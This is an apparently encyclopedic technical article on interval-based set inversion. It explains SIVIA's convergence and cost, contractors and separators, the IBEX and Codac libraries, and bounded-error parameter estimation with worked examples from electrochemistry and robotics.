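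Suppose F is convergent and Y is closed, and let a be a point for which f(a) is in the interior of Y, so that all outputs close enough to f(a) also lie in Y. As SIVIA repeatedly halves the box containing a, the enclosures all contain f(a) and shrink towards it. Once the box is small enough, its enclosure fits inside Y and SIVIA accepts the box. If f(a) is outside Y instead, it is a positive distance from Y because Y is closed, so the enclosure of a small enough box does not intersect Y and SIVIA rejects the box. Only points that f maps to the boundary of Y can remain undecided at every ε. Desrochers and Jaulin prove a more general version by contradiction, assuming an endless sequence of undecided boxes that shrinks to a.

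For the whole set, rather than single points, the usual measure of convergence is again the Hausdorff distance. The outer approximation converges to X in this distance if F is convergent, Y is closed and X is not empty. If it did not, then for some δ > 0 there would be boundary boxes of ever smaller width containing points at least δ away from X. Since the search box is closed and bounded, these boxes would accumulate at some point a, also at least δ away from X. Their enclosures would shrink to f(a) while still meeting Y. Since Y is closed, f(a) would be in Y, so a would be in X, which is a contradiction.

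If X is empty, the same argument shows that SIVIA rejects the whole search box once ε is small enough. Rejecting the whole box proves that the problem has no solution.

The inner approximation also requires that every point of X have points arbitrarily close to it whose values are in the interior of Y. Then there is a finite set of such points with every point of X within δ of one of them. Each point in the set is in an inner box when ε is small enough, and because the set is finite, some ε works for all of them.

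Jaulin and Walter proved in their original paper that SIVIA converges. In their summary for interval specialists, they describe the requirements for convergence as "a few realistic technical conditions". Kieffer and colleagues add that the proofs extend easily to the case where Y is a subpaving.

The extra condition for the inner approximation rules out thin parts of X, such as isolated points, curves and whiskers, but having no thin parts is not enough. For example, every real number satisfies f(x) = x − x ≤ 0, so X fills the whole search box. The natural inclusion function is convergent and returns [−h, h] on an interval of width h, but SIVIA never finds an inner box because every value of f lies on the boundary of Y.

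*Proving set inclusion via intervals* (Jaulin and Burger, 1999) gives a milder case. The inequality (x₁² + x₂²)(x₁² + x₂² − 1) ≤ 0 describes the disc of radius 1. At its centre the left side is 0, so adding even 10⁻⁶ to the left side would remove the centre from X. Whether SIVIA accepts small boxes containing the centre depends on how the formula is written. If x₁² + x₂² has the range [0, s] on such a box, with s below 1, the factored form gives [0, s] × [−1, s − 1] = [−s, 0], and the box is inner. The expanded form (x₁² + x₂²)² − (x₁² + x₂²) gives [−s, s²], which leaves the box undecided however small s is. The inner approximation still converges to the disc in Hausdorff distance, because SIVIA eventually accepts points as close to the centre as one likes.

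### Equations and isolated points

SIVIA finds no inner boxes for the equation x₁² + x₂² = 4 at any tolerance, as with the unit circle in the previous section. On the search box [0, 4] × [0, 4], it leaves 5, 9 and 17 boundary boxes at ε = 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Their total areas are 5, 2.25 and about 1.06, so the outer approximation shrinks toward the quarter circle. An engineer who needs inner boxes can relax the equation, for example to 3.9 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4.1. The solution set is then a ring about 0.05 wide, and inner boxes appear once ε is well below that width.

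In *The CtcInverse contractor provided in the Codac library*, Rohou (2024) considers systems of p equations in n unknowns where p is less than n. These systems have infinitely many solutions, which usually form a set of dimension n − p. SIVIA can enclose such a set from outside, but Rohou notes that its bisections limit its use in high dimensions.

An isolated solution is harmless for the outer approximation but not for the inner one. Let the requirement be

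(x₁² + x₂²)((x₁ − 3)² + x₂² − 1) ≤ 0.

Its solutions are the origin and the disc of radius 1 around (3, 0). SIVIA leaves boundary boxes around the origin at every ε, since f is 0 there and positive at all nearby points. As ε shrinks, the inner approximation fills the disc but stays at least 2 away from the origin. Its Hausdorff distance from X therefore never falls below 2, even though the part it misses in the limit has zero area.

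Persistent boundary boxes also do not prove that a solution exists. The inequality x² − 2x + 1 ≤ 0 has the single solution x = 1, while x² − 2x + 1.000001 ≤ 0 has none. With the natural inclusion function and the search interval [0, 2], SIVIA keeps boundary boxes next to x = 1 for both inequalities until the boxes are narrower than about half a millionth. Below that width, it rejects the whole interval for the second inequality.

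### How many boxes

For most problems with inequalities, the undecided boxes gather along the edge of X. Suppose that the edge is a smooth surface of area A (a length if n = 2), that f has one component and that F gives exact ranges. A box of side ε is then undecided only if it touches the edge. Measured at right angles to the surface, a cube of side ε extends between ε/2 and √n·ε/2 from its centre. The centres of the cubes that touch the surface therefore lie in a layer of thickness Kε, where K is between 1 and √n. The volume of this layer is about KAε, and there is one centre for every εⁿ of volume, so the number of boundary boxes is about

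KAε / εⁿ = KA / εⁿ⁻¹.

In the quarter ring, the two arcs have a combined length of 5π/2 and K averages 4/π, so the formula gives 10/ε. This agrees with the 10, 20 and 40 boundary boxes in the earlier table. In general, halving ε multiplies the number of boundary boxes by 2ⁿ⁻¹. Desrochers and Jaulin give the same growth rate, which they credit to one of Jaulin and Walter's 1993 papers. The larger boxes that SIVIA tests first do not change this rate for n ≥ 2, because there are only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ as many undecided boxes at twice the size.

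With six variables, a search box of side 1, and ε = 1/100, bisection continues to a width of 1/128 because 1/64 is too wide. If the boundary of X has the same area as one face of the search box, there are at least 128⁵, or about 34 billion, boundary boxes. Storing two double-precision endpoints per variable takes 96 bytes per box, or 3.3 terabytes in total. A full grid would have 128 times as many boxes.

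Desrochers and Jaulin ran an ordinary set inversion in two variables at about 700,000 bisections per second on a laptop processor. At that rate, 34 billion bisections take 13 or 14 hours, and halving ε once more would raise that to 18 days. With ten variables and the original ε, the estimate is about 400,000 years. Faster hardware helps little. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could reduce ε to a quarter of its size with six variables, but only to about half with ten.

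### The price of a loose inclusion function

If F overestimates, boxes that do not touch the edge can also be undecided, so the layer is thicker. In the ring example, we can write x₁² as x₁(x₁ + 1) − x₁, and x₂² likewise. This does not change the value at any point, but on a square of side ε in the quarter plane, it moves each end of the enclosure outward by 2ε. With ε = 0.25, the number of boundary boxes rises from 40 to 64, and the area of the inner approximation falls from 2.625 to 2.

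As ε shrinks, the looser formula still produces about 1.6 times as many boundary boxes, because its overestimation and the exact range both shrink in proportion to ε. It therefore increases K but doesn't change the exponent n − 1. With the mean value form, the error shrinks with the square of the box width, so the extra thickness becomes negligible for small boxes.

The exponent itself can get worse if f only touches the boundary of Y instead of crossing it. For (x − 1)² ≤ 0 on [0, 2], SIVIA leaves two boundary boxes at every ε = 1/2ᵏ, one on each side of the solution. If the same constraint is written as x² − 2x + 1 ≤ 0, it leaves 91 boundary boxes at ε = 1/1024. The natural inclusion function of this expanded form cannot reject boxes within about √(2ε) of the solution, so the number of boundary boxes grows like 1/√ε, even though the boundary of X is a single point.

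### What the 1993 estimates looked like in practice

Jaulin and Walter expected the stack to stay small even with many parameters. In the six-variable example above, 42 cuts lead from the search box to the smallest boxes, and each cut leaves one half on the stack for later, so the stack never holds more than 43 boxes. The lists of inner and boundary boxes grow quickly, but a program can write them to disk. Jaulin and Walter considered problems with fewer than about ten parameters realistic and named the exponential growth of computing time as the main limitation.

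Later algorithms solved problems of similar size quickly when they computed less than a full paving. Jaulin and Burger tested only whether a set A lies inside a set B, where A contains the possible parameter values of a model and B the values that make it stable. A box needs no further cutting once it lies inside B or outside A. If there is a gap between A and the edge of B, the algorithm therefore never has to follow either edge closely, and it finishes in finite time without a tolerance.

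They tested it on models with one to eight parameters, each known to be close to a nominal value. On a 1990s desktop computer, the proof took 0.02 seconds for one parameter, 0.2 seconds for five and 1.1 seconds for eight. Even so, they concluded that the computation required appears to grow exponentially with the number of parameters and that the method suits only problems of reasonable dimension.

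Jaulin's *A boundary approach for set inversion* also saves work, by inverting only the boundary of Y. This is enough if Y has some volume and f is continuous. A box whose enclosure misses this boundary lies entirely inside X or entirely outside, and determining which takes negligible computation. The algorithm still has to enclose the edge of X with small boxes, so the number of boxes grows at the same rate.

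### When f or Y is itself uncertain

So far, each point of the search box has been either in X or not. In practice, f may depend on quantities that nobody knows exactly. In an example from Desrochers and Jaulin, a point x is acceptable if its squared distance from a centre (a₁, a₂) is at most 4, and the centre could be anywhere in the unit square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Some points are within 2 of every possible centre, others are within 2 of none, and for the rest it depends on the centre's position. Desrochers and Jaulin call these regions the clear zone, the dark zone and the penumbra. In their search box, [−2, 4] × [−2, 4], the penumbra covers about 16 of the 36 units of area.

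Ordinary SIVIA handles the uncertainty in a₁ and a₂ by putting their intervals into the formula. On the box [2.2, 2.4] × [0.4, 0.6] this gives [1.44, 6.12], so the box is undecided. Splitting it cannot help, because even the single point (2.3, 0.5) gives [1.69, 5.54]. SIVIA therefore cuts the whole penumbra into boxes of width ε or less. Since the penumbra has positive area, the number of boxes grows like 1/εⁿ instead of 1/εⁿ⁻¹.

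Thick set inversion adds a test that can prove that a box lies in the penumbra. It encloses the smallest and largest possible values of f separately:

- The squared distance to the nearest possible centre is in [1.44, 1.96] everywhere on the box, so for every point some centre is close enough.
- The squared distance to the farthest possible centre is in [5.09, 6.12], so for every point some other centre is too far away.

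The whole box is therefore in the penumbra, and the algorithm stops cutting it. The same idea works if Y is uncertain but lies between two known sets. The remaining undecided boxes gather along the edges of the penumbra, which are curves again. A user can then also distinguish doubt caused by the data from doubt that a smaller ε would remove.

Desrochers and Jaulin measured the savings on a problem where both f and Y are uncertain. Y lies between discs of radius 1 and 2, and f shifts each point by a vector known only to be in [0.7, 1.3] × [−0.02, 0.02].

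| ε | Bisections, ordinary method | Time (s) | Bisections, thick set inversion | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,215 | 0.003 | 783 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 8,043 | 0.013 | 1,623 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | 470,407 | 0.67 | 13,383 | 0.18 |
| 0.005 | 1,867,707 | 2.65 | 26,823 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 | 29,722,487 | 42.0 | 107,443 | 6.2 |

Between the last two rows, the side of the smallest boxes halves twice. The number of bisections grows 16-fold for the ordinary method and fourfold for thick set inversion, as one would expect if the smallest boxes cover an area in the first case and a curve in the second. At ε = 0.001, thick set inversion needs 277 times fewer bisections but is only seven times as fast, and at ε = 0.1 it is slower than the ordinary method.

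Another weakness is that the method treats the uncertainties in the components of f as independent. If one unknown quantity affects two components, the method allows combinations of values that cannot occur together. The computed penumbra may then include points that a joint analysis could classify as inside or outside the solution set.

Desrochers and Jaulin also applied the method to a 46-minute survey near Brest in October 2015 by Daurade, an underwater robot that searches for mines. They wanted to find which parts of the sea floor its sonar had covered. At each of 2,760 moments, the sonar covered a disc of radius 50 metres around the robot, but the robot had no GPS under water, and the uncertainty in its position grew to 17 metres by the end. In less than three minutes, the algorithm divided the map into areas certainly covered, areas certainly missed and an undecided penumbra, which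 was wider where the position was less certain. Classifying the points in the penumbra would have required better position data.

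## Contractors and separators: shrinking boxes before splitting them

SIVIA bisects every undecided box, even when a few lines of arithmetic would rule out most of it. A contractor avoids many of these bisections by first removing parts of the box that provably contain no solution.

A contractor for a set X is an operator C that takes a box and returns a box, possibly empty, with two properties:

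1. C([x]) lies inside [x].
2. C([x]) contains every point of X that lies in [x].

In *The Codac Library*, Rohou, Desrochers and Le Bars (2024) call the first property contraction and the second consistency. They point out that because no contractor loses a solution, one can combine contractors, call them in any order and repeat them freely.

SIVIA's rejection test is a crude contractor. *Contractor Programming* (Chabert and Jaulin, 2009) describes it as binary because it returns the empty set if F([x]) misses Y and the whole box otherwise. A better contractor can also return a smaller, nonempty box. The best contractor, called minimal, returns the smallest box that contains all the points of X in [x].

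### Forward and backward through a formula

The usual way to build a contractor is to run the formula forward, from inputs to output, and then backward. For the earlier ring 4 ≤ x₁² + x₂² ≤ 9 and the box [0, 4] × [2.5, 4], let a = x₁², b = x₂² and s = a + b.

1. Forward: a is in [0, 16] and b in [6.25, 16], so s is in [6.25, 32].
2. The requirement puts s in [4, 9], which leaves [6.25, 9].
3. Backward through the sum: a = s − b is in [6.25, 9] − [6.25, 16] = [−9.75, 2.75]. Since a was already in [0, 16], this leaves [0, 2.75]. In the same way, b = s − a is in [3.5, 9], which leaves [6.25, 9].
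4. Backward through the squares: x₁ is in [0, √2.75], or about [0, 1.658], and x₂ is in [2.5, 3].

One pass has reduced the area from 6 to 0.83. Plain SIVIA needs four cuts and nine tests to reduce the undecided area of this box to 1.5.

A second pass changes nothing because the contracted box is already minimal. The outer circle now crosses it from one corner, (0, 3), to the opposite one, (1.658, 2.5), so every strip along a side contains solutions, and only bisection can make further progress.

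Rohou traces the algorithm, known as HC4Revise, to a 1999 paper by Frédéric Benhamou and colleagues. Chabert and Jaulin say its running time is proportional to the length of the formula, so a pass takes only a few times as long as SIVIA's test. Some methods for neural networks run a similar backward step with linear bounds instead of intervals.

The backward step sometimes produces two intervals where a box can hold only one. IBEX's *Contractors*, a chapter in the manual of a C++ library for interval methods, gives the example (x − y)² = z with x in [0, 10], y in [0, 4] and z in [9, 16]. Inverting the square puts x − y in [−4, −3] or [3, 4]. The contractor has to cover both, so it continues with [−4, 4], which shrinks x to [0, 8].

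Other interval methods are also contractors. The interval Newton step is a contractor for an equation if one intersects its result with the original box. Another contractor encloses the solutions in a polytope and uses linear programming to compute the box around it.

### Several constraints at once

Each constraint has its own contractor, and shrinking a box with one contractor may let another shrink it further. Suppose that the points in the ring must also satisfy x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. On the box [0, 1.658] × [2.5, 3], the new constraint requires x₁ ≥ 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 2.658. The ring then requires x₂² ≤ 9 − 1.5² = 6.75, so x₂ ≤ 2.598. The box is now [1.5, 1.658] × [2.5, 2.598], and neither contractor can shrink it further.

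This repetition is called propagation. To avoid useless calls, IBEX keeps an agenda of active contractors. After a successful contraction, it puts back only the contractors that depend on a variable the contraction may have changed.

Propagation can take very many rounds, so programs stop when the gains become small. By default, IBEX ignores a contraction that removes no more than 1% of a variable's interval, but according to its manual, this threshold gives no information on the distance to the true end result. For example, the constraints x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = 0.995·x₁ on [0, 1] × [0, 1] have only the solution (0, 0), and endless propagation would converge to it. But the first gain is only 0.5%, so propagation stops with almost the whole box left. This box is a correct result because it contains the solution, but it is useless for locating it.

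Even complete propagation may not give the smallest box. In the ring example, the largest x₂ that satisfies both constraints is (1 + √17)/2, or about 2.562, while propagation stopped at 2.598. Each constraint alone allows the larger value, but for different values of x₁. Shaving can remove the excess by applying the contractors to a thin slice at the edge of the box and discarding the slice if nothing remains. For x₂ in [2.57, 2.598], the ring requires x₁ ≤ 1.548 and the other constraint requires x₁ ≥ 1.57, so the slice contains no solution. Shaving gives tighter boxes but calls the contractors many more times.

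### Proving inner boxes with the complement

A contractor for X removes only points outside X, but returning a box unchanged doesn't prove that the box lies in X. For the ring, the contractor above returns both [0, 1] × [2.1, 2.8] and [0, 1] × [2, 3] unchanged. The first lies entirely in X, but the second contains (1, 3), which is outside X.

To prove that points are in X, one applies a contractor for the complement of X, since such a contractor removes only points in X. For the ring, the complement consists of the points with x₁² + x₂² < 4 and those with x₁² + x₂² > 9. On [0, 1] × [2, 3], the sum is in [4, 10], so the first condition leaves nothing. For the second, x₂² must exceed 9 − 1 = 8, which leaves [0, 1] × [2.828, 3]. This proves, without any splits, that [0, 1] × [2, 2.828] lies in X. SIVIA needs three splits and seven tests to prove that just [0, 1] × [2, 2.5] lies in X.

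This depends on the strict inequality. Chabert and Jaulin relax it to x₁² + x₂² ≤ 4, which is safe but keeps the corner (0, 2). A contractor must return a single box, and the smallest box containing both that corner and the strip at the top is the whole of [0, 1] × [2, 3], so the proof fails. The same happens whenever a box has points outside X on two opposite sides. On [0, 1.5] × [0, 3], the complement occupies parts of [0, 1.5] × [0, 2] and of [0, 1.5] × [2.598, 3], and a single box around both also covers the solutions between them. Chabert and Jaulin therefore suggest keeping the two pieces as separate boxes, which proves that everything between them lies in X.

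### Separators and their algebra

A separator combines the two contractors. Jaulin and Desrochers (2014), in *Introduction to the Algebra of Separators with Application to Path Planning*, define it as a pair (Sⁱⁿ, Sᵒᵘᵗ) for which Sⁱⁿ([x]) and Sᵒᵘᵗ([x]) together cover [x]. The outer contractor Sᵒᵘᵗ removes only points outside X, and the inner contractor Sⁱⁿ removes only points inside X. No point is both inside and outside X, so each point of [x] stays in at least one of the two contracted boxes. The intersection of these boxes, called the remainder, is the only part of [x] still to be classified.

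A separator for a combination of simple sets can be built from the separators for those sets. In this table, ∩ between two contractors means the intersection of the boxes they return, and ∪ means the smallest box that contains both.

| Set | Inner contractor | Outer contractor |
|---|---|---|
| complement of X₁ | S₁ᵒᵘᵗ | S₁ⁱⁿ |
| X₁ ∩ X₂ | S₁ⁱⁿ ∪ S₂ⁱⁿ | S₁ᵒᵘᵗ ∩ S₂ᵒᵘᵗ |
| X₁ ∪ X₂ | S₁ⁱⁿ ∩ S₂ⁱⁿ | S₁ᵒᵘᵗ ∪ S₂ᵒᵘᵗ |
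| X₁ without X₂ | S₁ⁱⁿ ∪ S₂ᵒᵘᵗ | S₁ᵒᵘᵗ ∩ S₂ⁱⁿ |

A point outside either set is outside X₁ ∩ X₂, so only one outer contractor needs to remove it. To prove that a point is in X₁ ∩ X₂, both inner contractors must remove it. Jaulin and Desrochers also define a relaxed intersection, which allows a given number of conditions to be violated and is useful when some measurements are wrong.

Contractors have no complement operation, because an outer contractor for X gives no way to prove that points are in X. Without separators, a programmer therefore has to write out the complement by hand. Jaulin and Desrochers illustrate this with a wire loop game, in which a robot arm with two joints moves a loop along a curved wire without touching it. In their two-dimensional version, the loop is a segment of length 1 at the end of the arm, and the wire is the edge of a region Y. A position is allowed if the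 inner end of the segment is in Y and the outer end is not. If f₂ and f₃ map the joint angles to the positions of the inner and outer ends, respectively, the set of allowed joint angles is f₂⁻¹(Y) ∩ f₃⁻¹(complement of Y). Replacing Y by its separator in this expression gives the separator for the whole problem.

The two contractors need the same forward pass through f, so a separator can run it once and then run a backward pass for each.

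If Y comes from a map or a polygon, there may be no convenient inequality for it. One can still build a contractor for its edge by taking the smallest box around the parts of the edge in [x]. The rest of [x] does not meet the edge, so testing one point in each connected part of it shows whether that part is inside or outside Y. The *Separators* chapter of the IBEX manual describes this method for polygons, using the winding number (how many times the edge goes around the point) as the test.

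### Paving with a separator

The paving algorithm of Jaulin and Desrochers replaces SIVIA's two tests with one call to a separator. It starts with the search box on a list and repeats these steps until the list is empty:

1. Take a box [x] from the list and compute Sⁱⁿ([x]) and Sᵒᵘᵗ([x]).
2. Add the part of [x] that Sⁱⁿ removed to the inner approximation, and discard the part that Sᵒᵘᵗ removed.
3. Replace [x] with the remainder.
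4. If the remainder is narrower than ε, make it a boundary box. Otherwise, bisect it and put both halves on the list.

For the quarter ring in [0, 4] × [0, 4], the first call trims the search box to [0, 3] × [0, 3], because no solution has a coordinate above 3. The next table compares the complete run, which uses one forward-backward pass per contractor, with two earlier runs of SIVIA. The true area of the quarter ring is about 3.93.

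| Method | ε | Boxes processed | Boundary boxes | Area of inner approximation | Area of outer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIVIA | 1 | 29 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| SIVIA | 0.25 | 179 | 40 | 2.63 | 5.13 |
| Separator | 1 | 21 | 11 | 2.87 | 4.97 |

The separator brackets the area more tightly with 21 boxes than SIVIA does with 179. Each call takes more computation than a test because it makes one forward pass and up to three backward passes, one for the ring and one for each of the two parts of its complement. The total is at most 84 passes, less than half of SIVIA's 179. But the separator locates some stretches of the edge less precisely, because its largest boundary box measures 0.78 by 0.65, while SIVIA's boundary boxes have sides of 0.25.

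Contraction doesn't remove the exponential growth described in the previous section. Where the edge of X is slanted, it soon runs through the trimmed boxes from corner to corner, and contraction stops. Contraction helps much more when X is a single point or a very small region, because it can then trim the box from all sides. Rohou and colleagues note that some problems need no bisection, which allows contractors to handle many more variables than a full paving could.

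### Contractor programming

Chabert and Jaulin wanted users to build their own solvers. They complained that existing software for real-valued constraints let people enter equations and set parameters but not change the method. In their contractor programming, every technique is a contractor, and operations such as intersection, union, composition and repetition turn contractors into new ones. For example, they write the propagation algorithm HC4 as propag(HC4Revise(c₁), …, HC4Revise(cₘ)), and putting "shave" in front of it gives an older method, 3B consistency.

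The paver is a general program that runs any list of contractors. It calls each in turn on the current box, stores what each removes in that contractor's own subpaving, and bisects the box when none can remove anything. For the ring, the list has an outer contractor, an inner contractor and a "precision contractor", which returns the empty set for any box of width ε or less. The precision contractor's subpaving consists of the boundary boxes. Without this contractor, the paver would never finish, because the other two never remove points on the edge of the ring. Chabert and Jaulin prove that the paver terminates if every point is removed by at least one contractor.

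The paver can answer different questions if we change its list of contractors. For example, with one contractor that removes points outside a set A and another that removes points inside a set B, it can prove that A lies inside B, as Jaulin and Burger did for stability.

Applying contractors in a suitable order can also save time. Chabert and Jaulin consider five points in the plane, two of them fixed, with six known distances between them. Finding the three unknown points together requires solving six equations in six unknowns. It is generally faster to solve one triangle at a time. Each new point has two possible positions, so this takes at most seven systems of two equations. A combination of contractors can implement this strategy if the program bisects the coordinates of one point before those of the next.

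Their software, Quimper, took about 1.2 seconds to divide a square into levels of a function with a paving of 17,768 boxes, and about 2.2 seconds to produce a paving of 40,844 boxes for a set inclusion problem. They give no times for plain SIVIA on the same problems, so these figures show that the method is practical but not how much time it saves.

### When contraction does nothing

Forward-backward contraction, like interval arithmetic, treats two occurrences of a variable as independent. On the box [0, 4] × [2.5, 4], a pass through the original ring formula removed 86% of the area. A pass through the looser formula from the previous section, which writes x₁² as x₁(x₁ + 1) − x₁ and likewise for x₂², removes nothing. The forward pass gives [0.75, 37.5] for the sum, and the bounds from the backward pass are too loose to narrow either variable.

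The repeated quantity may also be an uncertain measurement. Chabert and Jaulin looked for the parameters p₁ and p₂ of the model 20·exp(−p₁t) − 8·exp(−p₂t), given ten measurements at times known only to within an interval. Because t occurs twice, standard contraction at a precision of 0.01 found very few inner boxes and gave a blurred outer approximation. They therefore split each time interval inside the contractors, which kept the paving two-dimensional, whereas treating the ten times as extra variables would have raised the dimension to 12. The outer contractor takes the smallest box around the results for all the pieces. The inner contractor tries sample times, since one suitable time is enough to make a parameter pair consistent with a measurement. The result was much sharper, but at a precision of 0.001 it took 26 seconds, mainly because of the splitting.

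Contraction can fail even if no variable occurs twice in any constraint, because each constraint may be too weak on its own. The IBEX manual gives the example of x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. For every x₁ in the interval, some x₂ satisfies the first constraint and a possibly different x₂ satisfies the second, so neither constraint's contractor removes anything. But adding the constraints shows that x₁ ≤ 0. A contractor based on linear programming uses both constraints at once and halves the box.

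For systems of equations, Rohou explains that these two weaknesses leave clusters of small boxes around the solution set. He presents a remedy, based on a 2024 proof by Jaulin, that uses the mean value form (or centred form) for the backward pass as well and combines the equations before contracting, a step called preconditioning. For example, neither x₁ + x₂ = 0 nor x₁ − x₂ = 0 contracts the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Adding and subtracting them gives 2x₁ = 0 and 2x₂ = 0, which contract any box around the origin to a single point. The contractor also intersects the enclosure from the mean value form with the ordinary one. Rohou contributed the automatic computation of the necessary derivatives during the forward pass.

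### IBEX and Codac

Two open-source libraries implement these methods. One of them, IBEX, began in 2007, and Chabert was its main developer between 2008 and 2018. It has three layers: an interval calculator, a library for contractor programming, and a ready-made solver and global optimizer. Its manual documents contractors and separators in detail, although some entries, including those on separators from pairs of contractors, are still marked "to be completed". Other researchers have written plugins, including one for affine arithmetic, which tracks some dependencies between variables.

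Codac (Catalog Of Domains And Contractors) grew out of two earlier libraries, Tubex and pyIbex, and was designed with robotics in mind. Besides boxes, it handles tubes, which enclose an uncertain trajectory between a lower and an upper one, and thick sets, which lie between an inner and an outer set. Its contractors cover ordinary formulas, geometric constraints, differential equations and time delays.

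Codac is now in its second version. *A short introduction to Codac* (Le Bars, Godard and colleagues, 2025) lists interfaces for Python, C++ and Matlab, contractors that use the centred form, and 21 contributors, including Chabert and Jaulin. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offers version 2.0.0 for Python 3.8 to 3.14 on Linux, Windows and macOS, so most users can install it without compiling anything. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded changes to Codac's code as recently as February 2026.

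## Parameter estimation with bounded errors

SIVIA's original purpose was bounded-error estimation, the search for every vector p of a model's parameters that keeps the outputs within stated distances of the measurements. Let e(p) be the vector of the differences between m measured and predicted values, and let E be the box of acceptable errors. The set of acceptable parameters is

S = {p : e(p) ∈ E} = e⁻¹(E),

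so finding it is a set inversion problem. The search box contains all the parameter values that the experimenter considers possible beforehand.

According to Jaulin and Walter, the bounds may be known, such as the accuracy on a sensor's specification sheet, or may only express how much disagreement between model and data the user will tolerate. Further requirements on the parameters, such as stability, add inequalities. Extra measurements add much less computation than extra parameters. Each measurement makes every test a little longer, but SIVIA bisects only the parameter space, so the number of boxes grows exponentially only with the number of parameters.

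### One exponential and three readings

Let the model be y = exp(−pt), a decay with unknown rate p, and suppose that y(1) is in [0.3, 0.5] and y(2) is in [0.1, 0.2]. Taking logarithms shows that the first reading restricts p to [−ln 0.5, −ln 0.3], or about [0.693, 1.204]. The second restricts p to [−(ln 0.2)/2, −(ln 0.1)/2], or about [0.805, 1.151]. The second interval lies inside the first, so it is the acceptable set.

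SIVIA finds the set without taking logarithms. With the search interval [0, 2] and ε = 1/8, it tests 15 intervals. Two are inner boxes, which together make up [0.875, 1.125]. The boundary boxes on either side extend the outer approximation to [0.75, 1.25].

Now add a faulty third reading, with y(3) in [0.5, 0.6]. It requires p to be between about 0.170 and 0.231, which is incompatible with both other readings, so S is empty. SIVIA proves this in five tests. After cutting [0, 2] and then [0, 1], it rejects all three remaining pieces:

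- On [0, 0.5], exp(−p) is at least 0.606, but the first reading allows at most 0.5.
- On [0.5, 1], exp(−3p) is at most 0.224, but the third reading requires at least 0.5.
- On [1, 2], exp(−3p) is at most 0.05, so the third reading again rules out the whole interval.

An empty set proves that at least one of the model, the error bounds and the search interval is wrong, but it does not show which. Here the third reading seems most likely to be wrong because the other two agree, but if the real process decays and then recovers, all three readings may be correct and the model wrong.

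The set can be nonempty even when the assumptions are wrong. Suppose the true rate is 1, so y(3) is about 0.050, but a fault puts the third reading in [0.07, 0.09]. This reading requires p to be between about 0.803 and 0.886, and S shrinks to [0.805, 0.886]. The estimate looks more precise than before but no longer contains the true rate.

### What least squares can hide

Least squares, the usual alternative, finds the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared errors. If we use the midpoints 0.4 and 0.15 for the first two readings, the minimum is at p ≈ 0.928, well inside the acceptable set. Adding 0.55 for the faulty third reading moves it to p ≈ 0.573. The model's outputs are then 0.564, 0.318 and 0.179, and all three violate their bounds. A careful user would notice the large errors, but least squares still returns an estimate, whereas SIVIA returns the empty set.

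Programs that fit nonlinear models usually start from a guess at the parameters and improve it step by step. Jaulin and Walter object that the guess is largely arbitrary and that the program may stop at a local minimum. If several parameter vectors fit equally well, the program returns only one, without indicating that others exist. Global optimisation can solve these problems, but scientists often want all acceptable values instead of the best one by a somewhat artificial criterion, and the usual error bars still depend on large-sample approximations with doubtful assumptions.

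Braems, Berthier and colleagues (2000), in *Guaranteed estimation of electrochemical parameters by set inversion using interval analysis*, give an example from electrochemistry. Their model of a metal dissolving at an electrode is

y = p₁exp(−p₃t) + p₂exp(−p₄t),

where t is a rescaled voltage. Exchanging the two terms does not change y, so every solution has an equally good twin. They generated 81 noise-free data points from 10⁻⁵exp(−0.4t) + 10⁻⁹exp(−0.8t) and fitted the model with the Gauss–Newton method, a standard local method for least squares. The result was about 9.6 × 10⁻⁶exp(−0.398t) + 3.6 × 10⁻⁷exp(−0.466t). The fitted curve looks perfect, but the coefficient of its smaller term is more than 350 times too large. Five other local methods also tended towards this wrong region.

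SIVIA's outer approximation contained both true solutions. It also contained a third cluster of undecided boxes with p₃ and p₄ both near 0.4, where the model is practically a single exponential. A smaller ε would shrink this cluster but increase the computing time. It is hard to distinguish one exponential from two with these data, because the smaller term is never more than about 1% of the larger. When Braems and colleagues added 5% noise, the estimate of p₄ became very inaccurate. They attributed this to the data and recommended a more informative experiment.

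### A study with real and simulated data

Braems and colleagues also studied a simpler reaction, modeled by y = p₁exp(−p₂t). They simulated current measurements with p₁ = 100, p₂ = 0.4 and errors spread uniformly over [−0.01, 0.01]. The search box was [10⁻⁶, 10⁶] × [0, 1].

| Assumed error bound | Interval for p₁ | Interval for p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [63.487, 141.457] | [0.085, 0.668] |
| 0.01 | [96.141, 103.908] | [0.370, 0.429] |
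| 0.001 | empty | empty |

The last row is correct, since the real errors were up to ten times as large as the assumed bound.

Plain SIVIA needed 3,859 bisections at ε = 0.01, 33,359 at ε = 0.001 and 538,971 at ε = 0.0001. The times were 2.2, 19.6 and 331, presumably in seconds (Braems and colleagues give no unit). This growth is expected for the edge of a two-dimensional region, though they call it exponential. Starting from a side of 10⁶, the three tolerances require 27, 30 and 34 halvings, so the number of bisections should grow about 8-fold and then 16-fold; it grew 8.6-fold and 16.2-fold. With contractors, Braems and colleagues could reach ε = 0.001 in less than five seconds on a 350 MHz Pentium II.

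They then used real measurements from a rotating electrode in a solution of an iron compound, with error bounds from the instrument's technical data. The acceptable set was empty, which led them to discover a wrong assumption about the chemistry. They had assumed that the solution initially contained none of the compound's reduced form, but the current was positive at high voltages, which conflicted with this. When they made the reduced form's initial concentration a third parameter, SIVIA found inner boxes, which proves that acceptable parameters exist. This concentration was between 2.039 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.191 × 10⁻⁷ moles per cubic centimetre, about 2% of the oxidised form's concentration.

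Contraction makes a large difference with four parameters. *Interval Constraint Propagation with Application to Bounded-Error estimation* (Jaulin, 2000) fitted a sum of two exponentials to ten readings, each with an error bound of 5% plus 0.1. Because the parameters had very different ranges, each side of a box had its own weight in computing the width. Classical SIVIA took 8 minutes on a 133 MHz Pentium at ε = 0.1. With contraction, it took 15 seconds and gave a better result, even at the coarser ε = 0.2.

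Often the experimenter only needs an interval for each parameter, so following the whole edge of S wastes computation. Jaulin wrote another algorithm that brackets the smallest box around S between an inner and an outer box. It took less than 8 seconds on the same problem. Milanese and Vicino had solved this problem in 1991 with signomial analysis, which took 10 minutes on a slower computer. Jaulin estimates that his algorithm would be about eight times as fast as theirs on the same machine, and its result was more accurate.

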